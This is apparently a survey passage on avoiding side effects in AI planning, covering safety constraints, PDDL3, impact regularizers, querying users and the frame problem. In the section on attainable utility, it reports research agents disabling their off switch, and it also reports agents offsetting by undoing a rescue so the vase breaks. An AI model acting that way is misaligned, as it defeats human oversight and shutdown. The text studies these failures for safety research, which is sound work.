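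The disavow option can miss a violation when a constraint can be satisfied in more than one way. Suppose a report must be kept on tape or on disk. It starts only on tape, and the agent has to empty the tape without filling the disk. The agent copies the report to the disk, erases the tape, and then deletes the report from the disk. Because the report was not on the disk at the start either, the planner disavows the threat posed by the deletion, and the report is lost. To prevent this, the planner should disavow a threat only if the constraint itself was already broken at the start.

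Each test takes time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of facts the action's effects mention and c is the number the constraint mentions. Deleting cache has two effects and the rule about lost items has two parts, so four comparisons are enough. The rule is just as short for 1,000 files, because the variable i stands for any file. The constraint's impact on the whole search is harder to predict. Rejecting actions leaves the planner fewer options, but the planner may also have to search much deeper, or it may never stop, so an agent that ought to refuse an order could keep searching for a safe plan instead.

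### Cleaning up afterwards

Some conditions matter only once the agent has finished. A person who opens a drawer to find a spoon should close it again, but needn't keep it closed the whole time. The constraint `restore(C)` covers such cases. With G for the agent's goal, a plan satisfies it if, for every θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

Under `restore`, anything that satisfied C at the start must satisfy it again at the end, unless the goal requires otherwise. `dont-disturb` takes priority over orders, which take priority over `restore`.

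The planner first finds a safe plan, ignoring the `restore` constraints. It then tests every effect of the plan against those constraints and adds a goal for each condition it has to restore. Restoring one condition can disturb another, as when someone wipes crumbs off a counter onto a clean floor, so the planner tests the new actions too. If it runs out of ways to achieve one of these goals, it drops that goal and tries the next.

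This method can leave damage that a different plan would have avoided. Suppose the modeller protects payroll with `restore(running(payroll))` and the planner chooses to delete cache. The agent has no command that restarts payroll, so the planner leaves it stopped, even though the safe plan would not have stopped it. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge this problem. The planner could reconsider its main plan, but it might then have to try every way of reaching the goal. They did not encounter the problem in the cases they studied, and they attribute this partly to most actions on computers and in kitchens being reversible. For example, an agent can decompress a file to search it, then compress it again. This agent cannot restart payroll after stopping it, so payroll needs `dont-disturb`.

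### What the modeller still has to supply

Weld and Etzioni's guarantee depends on the assumptions of classical planning. It also requires each action's description to list every predicate the action affects, which they call "unpalatable" but standard in planning. This requirement lets them set aside the ramification problem, leaving the modeller to identify each action's indirect effects.

The constraint on payroll therefore works only if someone has listed payroll among the effects of deleting cache. Otherwise, the test compares `¬exists(cache)` with `running(payroll)`, returns *false*, and allows the deletion. Listing the effect without the constraint would not prevent the deletion either. Traditionally, the same people wrote the model and the goal together, but *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) warns that people who set goals for a model learned from data may not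 know everything it contains.

Weld and Etzioni presented their method as an illustration and ended with a list of problems. They asked whether such constraints are the right way to represent harm, and how an agent could weigh one harm against another without heavy computation. Using up resources raises a similar difficulty, since some consumption is legitimate. They suggested telling the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but finding the plan that uses the least may require examining every plan.

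They also considered *vigilance*, meaning that the agent stops people from harming themselves. Computers already do a little of this when they ask whether a user really wants to delete all files. A more vigilant agent might tidy up while someone was still working, because it would not know what its users were trying to do, or it might spend all its time looking for dangers instead of doing its job. They thought the most important question was how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

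### Constraints on the whole course of a plan

PDDL itself acquired constraints with version 3. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, introduced operators that apply to the entire sequence of states a plan passes through. The two constraints on the disk become:

```
(:constraints (and
  (always (forall (?i - item)
            (or (on_disk ?i) (on_tape ?i))))
  (always (running payroll))))
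```

Modellers can put such constraints in the domain file. Gerevini and Long allowed this because some conditions, such as legal rules, must hold in every valid plan even though they are not physical limits. PDDL3 thus separates requirements from laws of the world, which prevents modellers from mistakenly treating a forbidden event as an impossible one.

Other operators describe order and repetition. The earlier rule that payroll may stop once but not twice can be written as `(at-most-once (not (running payroll)))` if the plan covers a single day. But the operators refer only to states, so a modeller who wants to forbid a particular command has to add a fluent that records its use.

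PDDL3 also has *preferences*, which a plan may violate for a penalty. The modeller gives each one a weight, and the planner adds the penalties to other quantities such as fuel use. This allows the trade-offs that Weld and Etzioni's approach lacked, but it also means that the planner may break a safety rule if doing so saves enough fuel or other resources.

The position of `forall` can also matter. If the modeller writes a single preference that all files survive, with `forall` inside it, the planner penalizes losing one file as much as losing a thousand, because it only counts whether the preference failed. Putting `forall` outside the preference creates a separate preference for each file, so each lost file adds to the penalty.

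| Constraint | When it must hold | If it is broken at the start | If it conflicts with the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| dont-disturb | after every action | the agent need not repair it | the agent refuses |
| restore | at the end | the agent need not repair it | the task comes first |
| always | in every state, including the first | no plan is valid | no plan is valid |
| preference for always | in every state, if possible | every plan pays the penalty | the planner weighs the costs |

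If even one file is already lost at the start, every task is impossible under the `always` rule above. To get the behaviour of `dont-disturb`, the modeller can write a separate `always` constraint for each item that is still safe when the task begins.

### Conditions to avoid

*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, by Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, studies the simplest constraint of this kind, an *avoid condition*. This is a formula φ that must be false in every state of the plan. For the disk, φ would be "some item is neither on disk nor on tape, or payroll is not running".

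One way to keep φ false is to translate the constraint into the ordinary planning language, for example by making "φ is false" a precondition of every action and part of the goal. A planner can also discard any state in which φ is true. Steinmetz and colleagues also tried to predict which permitted states inevitably lead to φ.

Their most successful predictor uses *traps*. A trap here is a set of states from which the agent can't reach the goal without making φ true. Suppose the tape drive is broken, so the agent can't copy paper. It can still safely delete old.log, but that leaves the disk 91% full, and deleting anything else is forbidden. The starting state and the state without old.log form a trap. Once the planner recognises the trap, it can stop searching and report that no safe plan exists.

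They tested the methods on planning-competition problems and on transport problems that forbid certain combinations of roads. Each attempt had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. The table gives the number of tasks solved. An impossible task counts as solved if the method proves that no safe plan exists.

| Method | Tasks with a safe plan (573) | Tasks without one (290) |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition on every action | 43 | 37 |
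| Translation through an automaton | 93 | 40 |
| Translation through a derived predicate | 152 | 65 |
| Discarding forbidden states | 271 | 83 |
| Discarding forbidden states and learning traps | 279 | 139 |

The translations did badly mainly because rewriting a complicated φ into the form the planner needs can make it exponentially longer. When a safe plan exists, discarding forbidden states works almost as well as anything else. Prediction helps most when no safe plan exists, which is when an agent should refuse or ask for help. This benefit may be smaller on ordinary tasks, because Steinmetz and colleagues designed the tasks with no safe plan to show the effect of prediction.

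### Hard constraints in recent planners

*Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) improves on the earlier translations by using regression to turn each `always` constraint into preconditions for only the actions that can affect it. Regressing the rule about lost items through the deletion of paper gives the condition that paper must already be on tape, which evasion also requires. Regressing the payroll rule through the deletion of cache gives a condition that is never true, so the planner can never delete cache.

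The translated problem provably has exactly the same valid plans as the original. Any mistake in the original model, such as a missing effect on payroll, therefore remains in the translation.

Their methods also avoid writing out each action for every combination of objects. On 280 problems with constraints, they produced seven or eight actions on average, while an older translator that writes out every combination produced about 21,000. The new models were far easier to read and debug, but the two new methods solved about as many problems (246 and 238) as the old one (245). The old translator still did best on problems with hundreds of constraints. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026), which translates constraints for robots that must plan both tasks and movements, reports that each added constraint takes about 30 to 80 milliseconds to translate.

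Other groups train language models to write the plans, partly because classical planners can run out of time on large problems. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on plans that a checking program had found to satisfy PDDL3 constraints, then had the models write their own plans and rewarded them based on the checker's results. One 14-billion-parameter model produced valid plans for 95.5% of test problems written in PDDL3 and broke a safety constraint in 0.5%. When the same problems were written in plain English, a format it had not seen in training, it succeeded in 84% and broke a constraint in 4%.

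The choice of training examples strongly affects whether a model's plans obey constraints. In *SLoSa*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) kept only problems where the constraint rules out the obvious plan but leaves another one. The disk problem fits because the constraint on payroll rules out deleting cache but allows copying and deleting paper. They trained a small model on these examples and an identical one on plans made without constraints, then tested both on 200 problems. The model trained without constraints reached the goal 35 times, and 28 of those plans broke a constraint. The model trained on the selected problems reached the goal 119 times and broke a constraint once.

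Two much larger general models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, succeeded on 26.5% and 31% of the same problems, but they had to answer without first reasoning step by step. Most of their failed plans failed because an action's preconditions did not hold. Because the checker stops at the first error, their safety violation rates of 0.5% and zero are weak evidence of how well they would follow the constraints in plans that could run.

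Xu and colleagues also put a checker between the trained model and a robot arm that stacks blocks, so that the arm carried out only plans that passed. In 30 trials, 19 plans passed, and the arm failed to complete five of them because it placed blocks inaccurately or could not reach far enough. The checker compared each plan with a description of the blocks that left out the arm's precision and reach.

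## Guarding against side effects nobody has listed

A constraint protects only what its designer thought to include. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase of water while moving a box across a room. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also damage the walls or short out an electrical socket, and nobody can list every accident. An objective that covers only moving the box gives no weight to the rest of the room, so the robot may do great damage for a tiny gain on that task.

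Amodei and colleagues remarked in a footnote that this problem seems related to the frame problem. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, make the connection by separating what a designer wants from the task from how the designer wants the agent to treat its environment, whatever the task. The second part has to cover everything that should stay the same. A designer could write it as a set of `dont-disturb` constraints, but *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments, describes this approach as laborious and brittle and calls for a general heuristic instead.

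### How goals come to leave things out

In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise describe six ways in which people end up with incomplete goals. Each could happen on the disk:

1. The operator doesn't realise that the effect can happen, having never heard that payroll uses cache.
2. The operator misunderstands a fluent, for example by taking `on_tape(paper)` to mean that the current version is on tape when any version counts.
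3. The operator doesn't know that the model contains `running(payroll)`, and so doesn't know how to ask for payroll to keep running.
4. The model has no such fluent, so even an operator who knows the danger can't directly make payroll part of the goal.
5. The model wrongly implies that nothing can stop payroll, and the operator relies on it.
6. The operator expects the agent to use common sense, as a human assistant would.

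They argue that learned models make several of these more likely, because the person setting the goal may not have helped write the model. If learned models bring planning systems into wider use, more of the people setting goals will also be untrained.

But they also see an advantage in learned models. A hand-written model for one task often lacks the vocabulary to describe side effects. A general-purpose learned model may have a very large vocabulary that covers facts unrelated to the task, and a planner could use it to avoid breaking a vase that isn't part of the goal. This works only if the learning program keeps such facts, so they want researchers to build programs that learn more of an action's effects than any one goal requires.

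The measures below compute a penalty from the agent's model, so they can catch a harm that the person setting the goal overlooked, but only if the model predicts it.

### Counting changed fluents

The simplest penalty, which Amodei and colleagues call "very naive", is the distance between the present state and the initial one. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a version for classical planning, in which a *fluent-preserving* plan reaches the goal while changing as few other fluents as possible.

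An ordinary cost-minimising planner can find such a plan once a program has translated the problem. In the translated problem, a special action ends the real plan after that plan reaches the goal. The planner must then tick off every fluent that the goal doesn't mention. Ticking off a fluent has a cost of 0 if the plan left it unchanged and 1 if the plan changed it, so the lowest-cost plan changes the fewest of these fluents.

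Suppose the operator has forbidden the agent to lose items but has not mentioned payroll. The agent can then either delete cache or copy paper and delete it. If the model lacks `running(payroll)`, deleting cache changes one fluent and the safe plan changes two, `exists(paper)` and `on_tape(paper)`. A planner that minimises change therefore stops payroll. (These counts include the deletion that the goal requires, which adds one to each plan.)

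Adding `running(payroll)` to the model raises the count for deleting cache to two. The plans now tie, because a new backup counts as much as a stopped service. Without the rule against losing items, the planner would instead delete paper, which changes only one fluent.

The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into fluents. If the model has a separate fluent for each of three payroll processes, deleting cache changes four fluents and the agent chooses the safe plan, though the disk is the same as before. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is either constant or constantly changing depending on how the model represents it.

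### Preserving what others can do

Klassen and colleagues propose that a side effect is harmful when it prevents someone else from doing what they could otherwise have done. In their Canadian wildlife domain, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares.

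A *goal-preserving* plan has the lowest possible score, where the score of a plan π is

Σ w(G, i) · [agent i can no longer reach goal G after π]

The sum runs over a list of goals that other agents might have. The bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and the weight w can represent how likely or how important a goal is. To compute the score, the translated problem saves a copy of the state after the truck arrives. The planner then looks for a plan for each animal in turn, restores the saved state between attempts, and incurs a penalty equal to the weight of any goal it gives up on.

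A *policy-preserving* plan instead protects the particular ways in which other agents intend to reach their goals. For this, the translation uses regression to find the conditions under which the rest of an animal's plan still works. Klassen and colleagues found these results for the truck, with three possible goals and all weights equal to 1:

| What the planner minimises | Fluents changed | Goals blocked | Animals' plans blocked | Planning time |
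|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the task | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| Changed fluents | 13 | 3 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| Blocked goals | not given | 1 | not given | 38.0 s |
| Blocked plans | not given | not given | 1 | 6.5 s |

Changing four fewer fluents didn't help the animals. In one of the other 11 problems, the plan with the fewest changes even blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open.

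In the disk example, suppose a clerk wants payroll to be running, and an author wants `paper` on the disk and can restore it from tape. Deleting `cache` blocks the clerk's goal and deleting `paper` outright blocks the author's, while the safe plan blocks neither. The method therefore finds the right plan, but the model must contain `running(payroll)`, the author's restore command, and both goals, and adding the clerk's goal is nearly the same as writing the payroll constraint.

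The result also depends on what the clerk can do. If the clerk can restore cache and restart payroll, the goal is still achievable, so deleting cache scores zero even though it interrupts payroll. A policy-preserving planner would count that interruption, but it would also count the author's extra step of restoring paper. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods need a vocabulary rich enough to express, for example, whether a vase is broken.

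### Keeping states within reach

*Relative reachability* needs no list of goals. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent for losing the ability to reach states. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y, and 0 if it can't. (Another version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.) For a current state s and a reference state s′, the measure is

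d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where the sum runs over all states x and |S| is their number. The agent's reward is then the task reward minus β · d, where β sets the strength of the penalty. An older measure asks only whether the agent can return to the reference state, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one.

For the disk, take the starting state as the reference. The table gives the number of states that each plan puts out of reach.

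| Commands and model | Delete cache | Copy paper, then delete it | Delete paper outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete and copy only | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Also restore from tape and erase from tape | 32 | 0 | 72 |
| The same four commands, but no `running(payroll)` in the model | 0 | 0 | 48 |

With only the delete and copy commands, the agent can reach 16 states from the start. Deleting cache leaves 8 of them reachable. Both ways of removing paper leave 4, because the agent can do nothing with paper afterwards. The backup doesn't reduce the penalty, since the agent has no command to restore it. The plan that stops payroll therefore gets the lowest penalty.

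If the agent can also restore and erase tape copies, it can undo the safe plan completely, so that plan's penalty is zero. The agent still can't restart payroll or recreate a lost file. The measure now ranks the plans correctly, but only if the model includes payroll. Without `running(payroll)`, deleting cache also appears fully reversible, and it takes one action instead of two.

These results depend on the agent's own commands, which may have little to do with what people need. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter agents can't.

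Computing the measure exactly requires knowing the reachability between every pair of states. Seven fluents give 128 states and 16,384 pairs, while the disk with 1,000 files has 2²⁰⁰¹ states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative set of states instead.

### Preserving the ability to do other tasks

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise reachability to *attainable utility preservation*. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for tasks it isn't trying to do. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward of kind i, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued reward i as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

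Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The agent divides this penalty by its total ability to earn the auxiliary rewards after doing nothing, multiplies the result by a weight λ, and subtracts it from the task reward. The reasoning is that an action that affects the ability to do many arbitrary tasks probably also affects the task people want done, even if nobody has specified it correctly.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that avoids being shut down gains the ability to earn almost any reward, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it from disabling its off switch. Krakovna and colleagues observed this in a test that compared the agent's behaviour with doing nothing throughout. Agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalised for all changes left it alone.

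Turner and colleagues tested the method on small grids, in tasks such as reaching a goal without pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. They generated the auxiliary rewards at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects. But each auxiliary reward is a function of the states in the agent's model. If the model merges states that differ only in whether payroll is running, every auxiliary reward is the same for both, so adding more won't reveal the harm.

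### The choice of reference state

All these measures compare the outcome with a reference state. The disk in the example changes only when the agent acts, so the starting state works well enough as the reference. Krakovna and colleagues designed tests for environments that change by themselves.

In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal square. Eating the sushi is irreversible. An agent with a relative reachability penalty that used the starting state as its reference took the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it. An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone.

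Another reference is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. The agent then has no reason to stop the person eating the sushi, because the person would have eaten it anyway. But in a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase before it fell off the end of a belt, then put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. In the disk example, the agent might earn its reward for getting usage below 90%, then restore paper from tape and fill the disk again.

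Turner and colleagues introduced a *stepwise* reference, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. It penalises each action only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its work later. Because an action's effects may be delayed, the agent simulates what would happen next if it acted and if it did nothing. With this reference, the agents in Krakovna and colleagues' tests left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe.

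However, an agent should sometimes undo the effects of its actions, which is called offsetting. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty for the vase applies when the door opens, and closing the door afterward doesn't remove it. They suggest using a causal graph to distinguish consequences of the goal, which the agent should leave alone, from changes it made along the way, which it may undo. They consider the problem of offsetting unsolved.

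Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, a car that compares the results of its actions with that crash has no reason to avoid spilling coffee on board, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### Whether impact measures avoid specifying values

Turner and colleagues claim that their agents avoid side effects without anyone specifying what counts as one. The agents' success with random auxiliary rewards supports this, at least for small grids. The claim might hold more widely because, as Amodei and colleagues argue, people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so disrupting it is more likely to do harm than good.

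Lindner and colleagues reply that an agent still needs some notion of which effects are bad. In their example, an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Changing the strength of the penalty doesn't help, because the agent shuts the plant down if the penalty is strong and still favours the toxic reaction if it is weak. The penalty can also discourage good side effects, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

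The same thing happens on the disk when the agent can only delete and copy. Relative reachability gives deleting cache a smaller penalty than the safe plan, so whatever the value of β, the agent either deletes cache, which stops payroll, or does nothing.

Designers can put values into these measures. Turner and colleagues' method allows auxiliary rewards that reflect what people care about, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps based on human feedback. But someone must supply those values, and Lindner and colleagues consider how to do this an open problem.

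Setting the strength of the penalty is also difficult. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent acts usefully. Lindner and colleagues object that the range of good settings can be very small, so one step down may turn an idle agent into a harmful one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the strength while the agent runs, with a mathematical guarantee on the rate of violations. The method also replaces the Q-values with any scoring function the designer chooses, which gives the designer another way to build in values.

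Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, raise two practical objections. The agent must explore to learn what it can reach or achieve, so the penalty may not protect anything when the agent first acts in the real world. The methods also generally assume that the agent can observe the whole state. Schimpf and Fluri argue for both objections but report no experiments.

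The claim therefore holds only in a weak sense. Nobody has to write a penalty for stopping payroll, but people still choose the fluents, the reference state and the strength of the penalty, and some of these choices can reverse the ranking of two plans. Lindner and colleagues propose one modest use of the penalty, which is to treat a high value as a sign that the agent should ask for guidance.

### Asking which facts may change

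In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) have the agent sort the features of the world into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. The agent asks the user about the uncertain features and leaves them alone until the user says it may change them.

To avoid tedious questions, the agent asks only about *relevant* features. A feature is relevant if the agent's best plan would change that feature under some possible set of answers. For example, a robot must reach a switch, and its fastest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot never asks about a box that no good route would disturb.

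If the agent can ask only once, about at most k features, it calculates how much worse off each question could leave it than the best alternative question of the same size, and asks the one with the smallest worst-case regret. In tests on a grid with ten carpets, this method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, with less computation. Its advantage over simpler methods was largest when there were many more relevant features than the agent could ask about. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers the case where the agent initially knows no safe plan and tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

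In the disk example, asking about one feature at a time isn't enough. If the agent asks whether `exists(paper)` may change, "yes" allows it to delete the only copy and "no" rules out the safe plan. The correct answer is "yes, once paper is on tape", but Zhang and colleagues discuss such conditions only as an extension. The modeller could instead add a feature `saved(paper)`, which is true as long as paper is on the disk or on tape. The operator can then forbid changes to `saved(paper)` and `running(payroll)` and allow the rest, which leaves only the safe plan.

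Asking the operator can sometimes reveal a harm that the model omits. Suppose the model lacks `running(payroll)` and the agent asks whether it may delete cache. An operator who knows that payroll needs cache will say no. But the agent can't warn that payroll is at risk, so the operator has to make the connection.

In *Worrying about the Vase*, Turner (writing as TurnTrout) suggested giving the agent a list of permitted changes and penalising all others. In 100 random grids, an agent using such a list broke nothing, while an ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. An incomplete list makes the agent less useful but not less safe, provided the agent can represent the harm. Turner acknowledges that the method tracks only changes in what kind of object something is. It would therefore not penalise passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive, which could erase the files but would still leave a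 hard drive.

An agent also has to learn when to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained language-model agents on negative examples, but none of the trained versions learned to ask when a task left it unclear which contact the user meant.

### Learning from people's reactions

When nobody can identify a harm beforehand, the agent may be able to learn about it after deployment. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the example of a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. The paper's agent learns a separate penalty for side effects and then plans again. The task keeps priority, but the agent may accept a limited loss of task performance, called *slack*, to reduce the penalty.

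The minimum slack needed to avoid all side effects is the difference in value between the best plan and the best harmless plan. If each action on the disk takes one minute, the fastest plan takes one minute and the harmless plan takes two, so the slack must be at least one minute.

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback in simulations of the rug and of a car splashing pedestrians:

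- *Corrections*, where a person stops the agent and names a better action, needed the fewest examples but require constant supervision.
- *Approval or disapproval* of randomly chosen actions greatly reduced side effects after 500 examples.
- *Demonstrations* didn't always work, even with more examples, because they give no information about situations the demonstrator never enters.

This approach can partly make up for a missing fluent. If the operator disapproves of deleting cache, the agent can learn to avoid that action without representing payroll. But if the model lacks `on_tape(paper)`, the agent can't learn that deleting paper is acceptable only when it has a backup. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore require a state representation rich enough for the agent to learn the side effects. They also limit the method to harms that are undesirable but not catastrophic, which would exclude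 the loss of an irreplaceable file.

Their alternative is for a person to change the environment, for example by covering the rug with a protective sheet. The agent then needs no new facts in its model. On the disk, the operator could move cache to a place the agent can't reach.

Recent studies look for similar problems in language-model agents. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether such agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that their task never mentions. It measures what an agent gives up to prevent harm, which may differ from the model's answers to questions about animals.

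*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents whose favours for one team may harm an absent team. Penalising the agents for such harm reduced it from 43.9% to 24.1% of the favours designed as traps, but they also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. The researchers also tried automatic feedback that identified exactly which piece of code had broken another team's tests. Their results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep granting favours in safer ways.

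## Keeping the reasoning within the time available

Even a model that contains everything a constraint needs is heuristically inadequate if the agent can't work out the harm before it acts.

### Three robots and a bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Dennett (1984) describes a robot called R1 that learns its spare battery is locked in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 finds the key and pulls the wagon out before the bomb goes off. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this but hasn't worked out that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb along with the battery.

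The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans as well as the intended effects. It proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as it starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. The third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of irrelevant ones, when the bomb goes off.

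R1D1 and R2D1 lack heuristic adequacy. Both have the facts they need and, with unlimited time, would have worked out where the bomb was going. R1 is harder to classify because Dennett describes its mistake in two ways. In the story, the bomb's movement follows from what R1 knows, but R1 doesn't look for that consequence. This is also a heuristic failure, though lack of time didn't cause it. Later in the essay, Dennett blames the STRIPS assumption that nothing changes except what an action's description lists. If the description of pulling the wagon doesn't mention the bomb, R1's model implies that the bomb stays in the room. More time would not correct that prediction, so on this account the model is epistemologically inadequate, and the designers have to add the missing effect.

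R2D1's labels make matters worse, for a reason Dennett quotes from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. Classical logic is monotonic, so axioms about relevance leave all the irrelevant conclusions in place and add statements that they are irrelevant. On the disk with 1,000 files, deleting cache leaves 1,999 of the 2,001 fluents unchanged. An agent like R1D1 might prove all 1,999 non-effects before it got to payroll, and one like R2D1 might also prove that each of them doesn't matter.

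Better knowledge wouldn't have saved R1D1 either. Dennett supposes that it knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb stays on the moving wagon. It would still have to find that number among all the others. Dennett compares such a robot to a walking encyclopedia that walks over a cliff despite its information about cliffs. McCarthy, in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), objected that the comparison leaves out the mechanism that uses the facts, which an encyclopedia would need in order to walk.

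### Whether anything might be relevant

Jerry Fodor argued that no one knows how to build a mechanism that considers only what is relevant, as it seems one should. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument, working out the consequences of an action is like confirming a scientific theory, where evidence from any field may turn out to matter. What is relevant depends on everything else the robot believes, so it can't set a limit in advance on what it may need to consider, a difficulty Fodor called "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

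In *Framing the Frame Problem*, Lormand (1991) rejects Fodor's conclusion but gives examples that show its appeal. The number of times the wheels turn might be crucial if their squeaking could set off the bomb, and even the colour of the walls might matter if it camouflaged the door. On the disk, copying paper to tape seems unrelated to payroll, but it would be related if payroll needed the same tape drive at that moment.

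Fodor's problem is how a reasoner knows what to look up, and fast retrieval doesn't solve it. In the encyclopedia's example, a search engine can instantly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone must first know to search for them. Likewise, an agent could quickly find every record that mentions both payroll and the tape drive, but only after something had prompted it to look.

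Several replies attack the standard Fodor sets. Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, trace his argument to a commitment to ideal rationality, and *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* rejects the underlying norm because nothing could satisfy it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott pointed out that people also often fail to foresee the effects of their actions, even with all the information they need. Fodor answered that admitting such limits doesn't settle where they should lie. This answer has some force for safety constraints, because although human error is a reasonable defence of a theory of the mind, it is a poor defence of an agent that stops payroll by mistake.

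Hubert Dreyfus argued that a program must recognise the context to pick out the relevant features, but can't recognise the context without already having relevant features, which leads to an infinite regress. According to Salay, in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, he drew the more radical conclusion that the problem will disappear only when AI stops relying on representations. Salay considers this too hasty. Giving up representations would also make it awkward to protect payroll, since the constraint has to refer to payroll somehow.

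Fodor's example of the fridgeon also supports an argument about computing time. Any particle is a fridgeon while Fodor's fridge is on, so a robot that records whether each particle is a fridgeon has to revise every record whenever someone switches the fridge on or off. Attending only to the facts that change then saves no time, because all of these facts change. Fodor concluded that designers need a rule for keeping such concepts out of the database, and that writing it would mean formalising our intuitions about relevance.

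Lormand replies that the robot can store the definition of a fridgeon without storing any facts about particular fridgeons. To find out whether a particular neutron is a fridgeon, it checks whether the neutron is a particle and the fridge is on, uses the answer, and erases it. Switching the fridge off then changes only one stored fact. The disk example already computes disk use this way, from the `exists` fluents. If a modeller instead gave each of 1,000 files a stored fluent meaning "the disk is at least 90% full", one deletion could change 1,000 stored facts.

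Lormand allows an exception for defined concepts the robot uses so often that it must keep them ready. A robot that needed facts about individual fridgeons at hand would have to do all the updating. That seems reasonable, and the reply deals convincingly with fridgeons. But it doesn't help with the tape drive, an ordinary object that matters to payroll only in unusual circumstances.

### Sleeping dogs and searching from both ends

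Most symbolic AI programs update only the parts of the model that an action is known to change and leave the rest alone. The encyclopedia credits McDermott with calling this the "sleeping dog" strategy, though Lormand attributes the term to the philosopher John Haugeland. When a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, it updates the cup's location and the cupboard's contents but doesn't check the room temperature or the teapot.

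If a spoon is resting in the cup, moving the cup also moves the spoon. The robot in the encyclopedia's example ignores this because its goal has nothing to do with spoons. Safety constraints often protect things unrelated to the goal, so the agent has to track whatever its constraints cover as well as what its goal requires.

Lormand points out that the strategy saves a robot from processing things that stay the same, but not from processing changes that don't matter. The wheels of the wagon really do turn. To avoid wasting time on them, Lormand proposes searching from both ends:

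1. Start from the goal of saving the battery and work backwards to what it depends on, which is how far the battery is from the bomb.
2. Start from the plan of pulling the wagon and look only for consequences that could affect where either of them is.
3. Find the rule that whatever is on a rolling wagon rides along with it, and conclude that the bomb will stay next to the battery.

An agent can do the same for payroll by searching backwards from `running(payroll)` and forwards from the deletion. Both searches reach `exists(cache)` after one step, whether the disk holds three files or 1,000, provided the agent can look up the rules for a fluent without reading through all of them. This is cone-of-influence reduction at run time, and it is the strongest argument for the view that a good representation makes relevance local.

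If there are too many rules even for this, Lormand suggests ranking them by how reliable they are, how likely they are to apply, and how useful they generally are, so that the robot tries the best ones first. But a rule about a rare disaster is seldom useful, so it will rank low, and the robot may have to act before reaching it. For safety, the builder would also need to rank rules by the severity of the harm involved.

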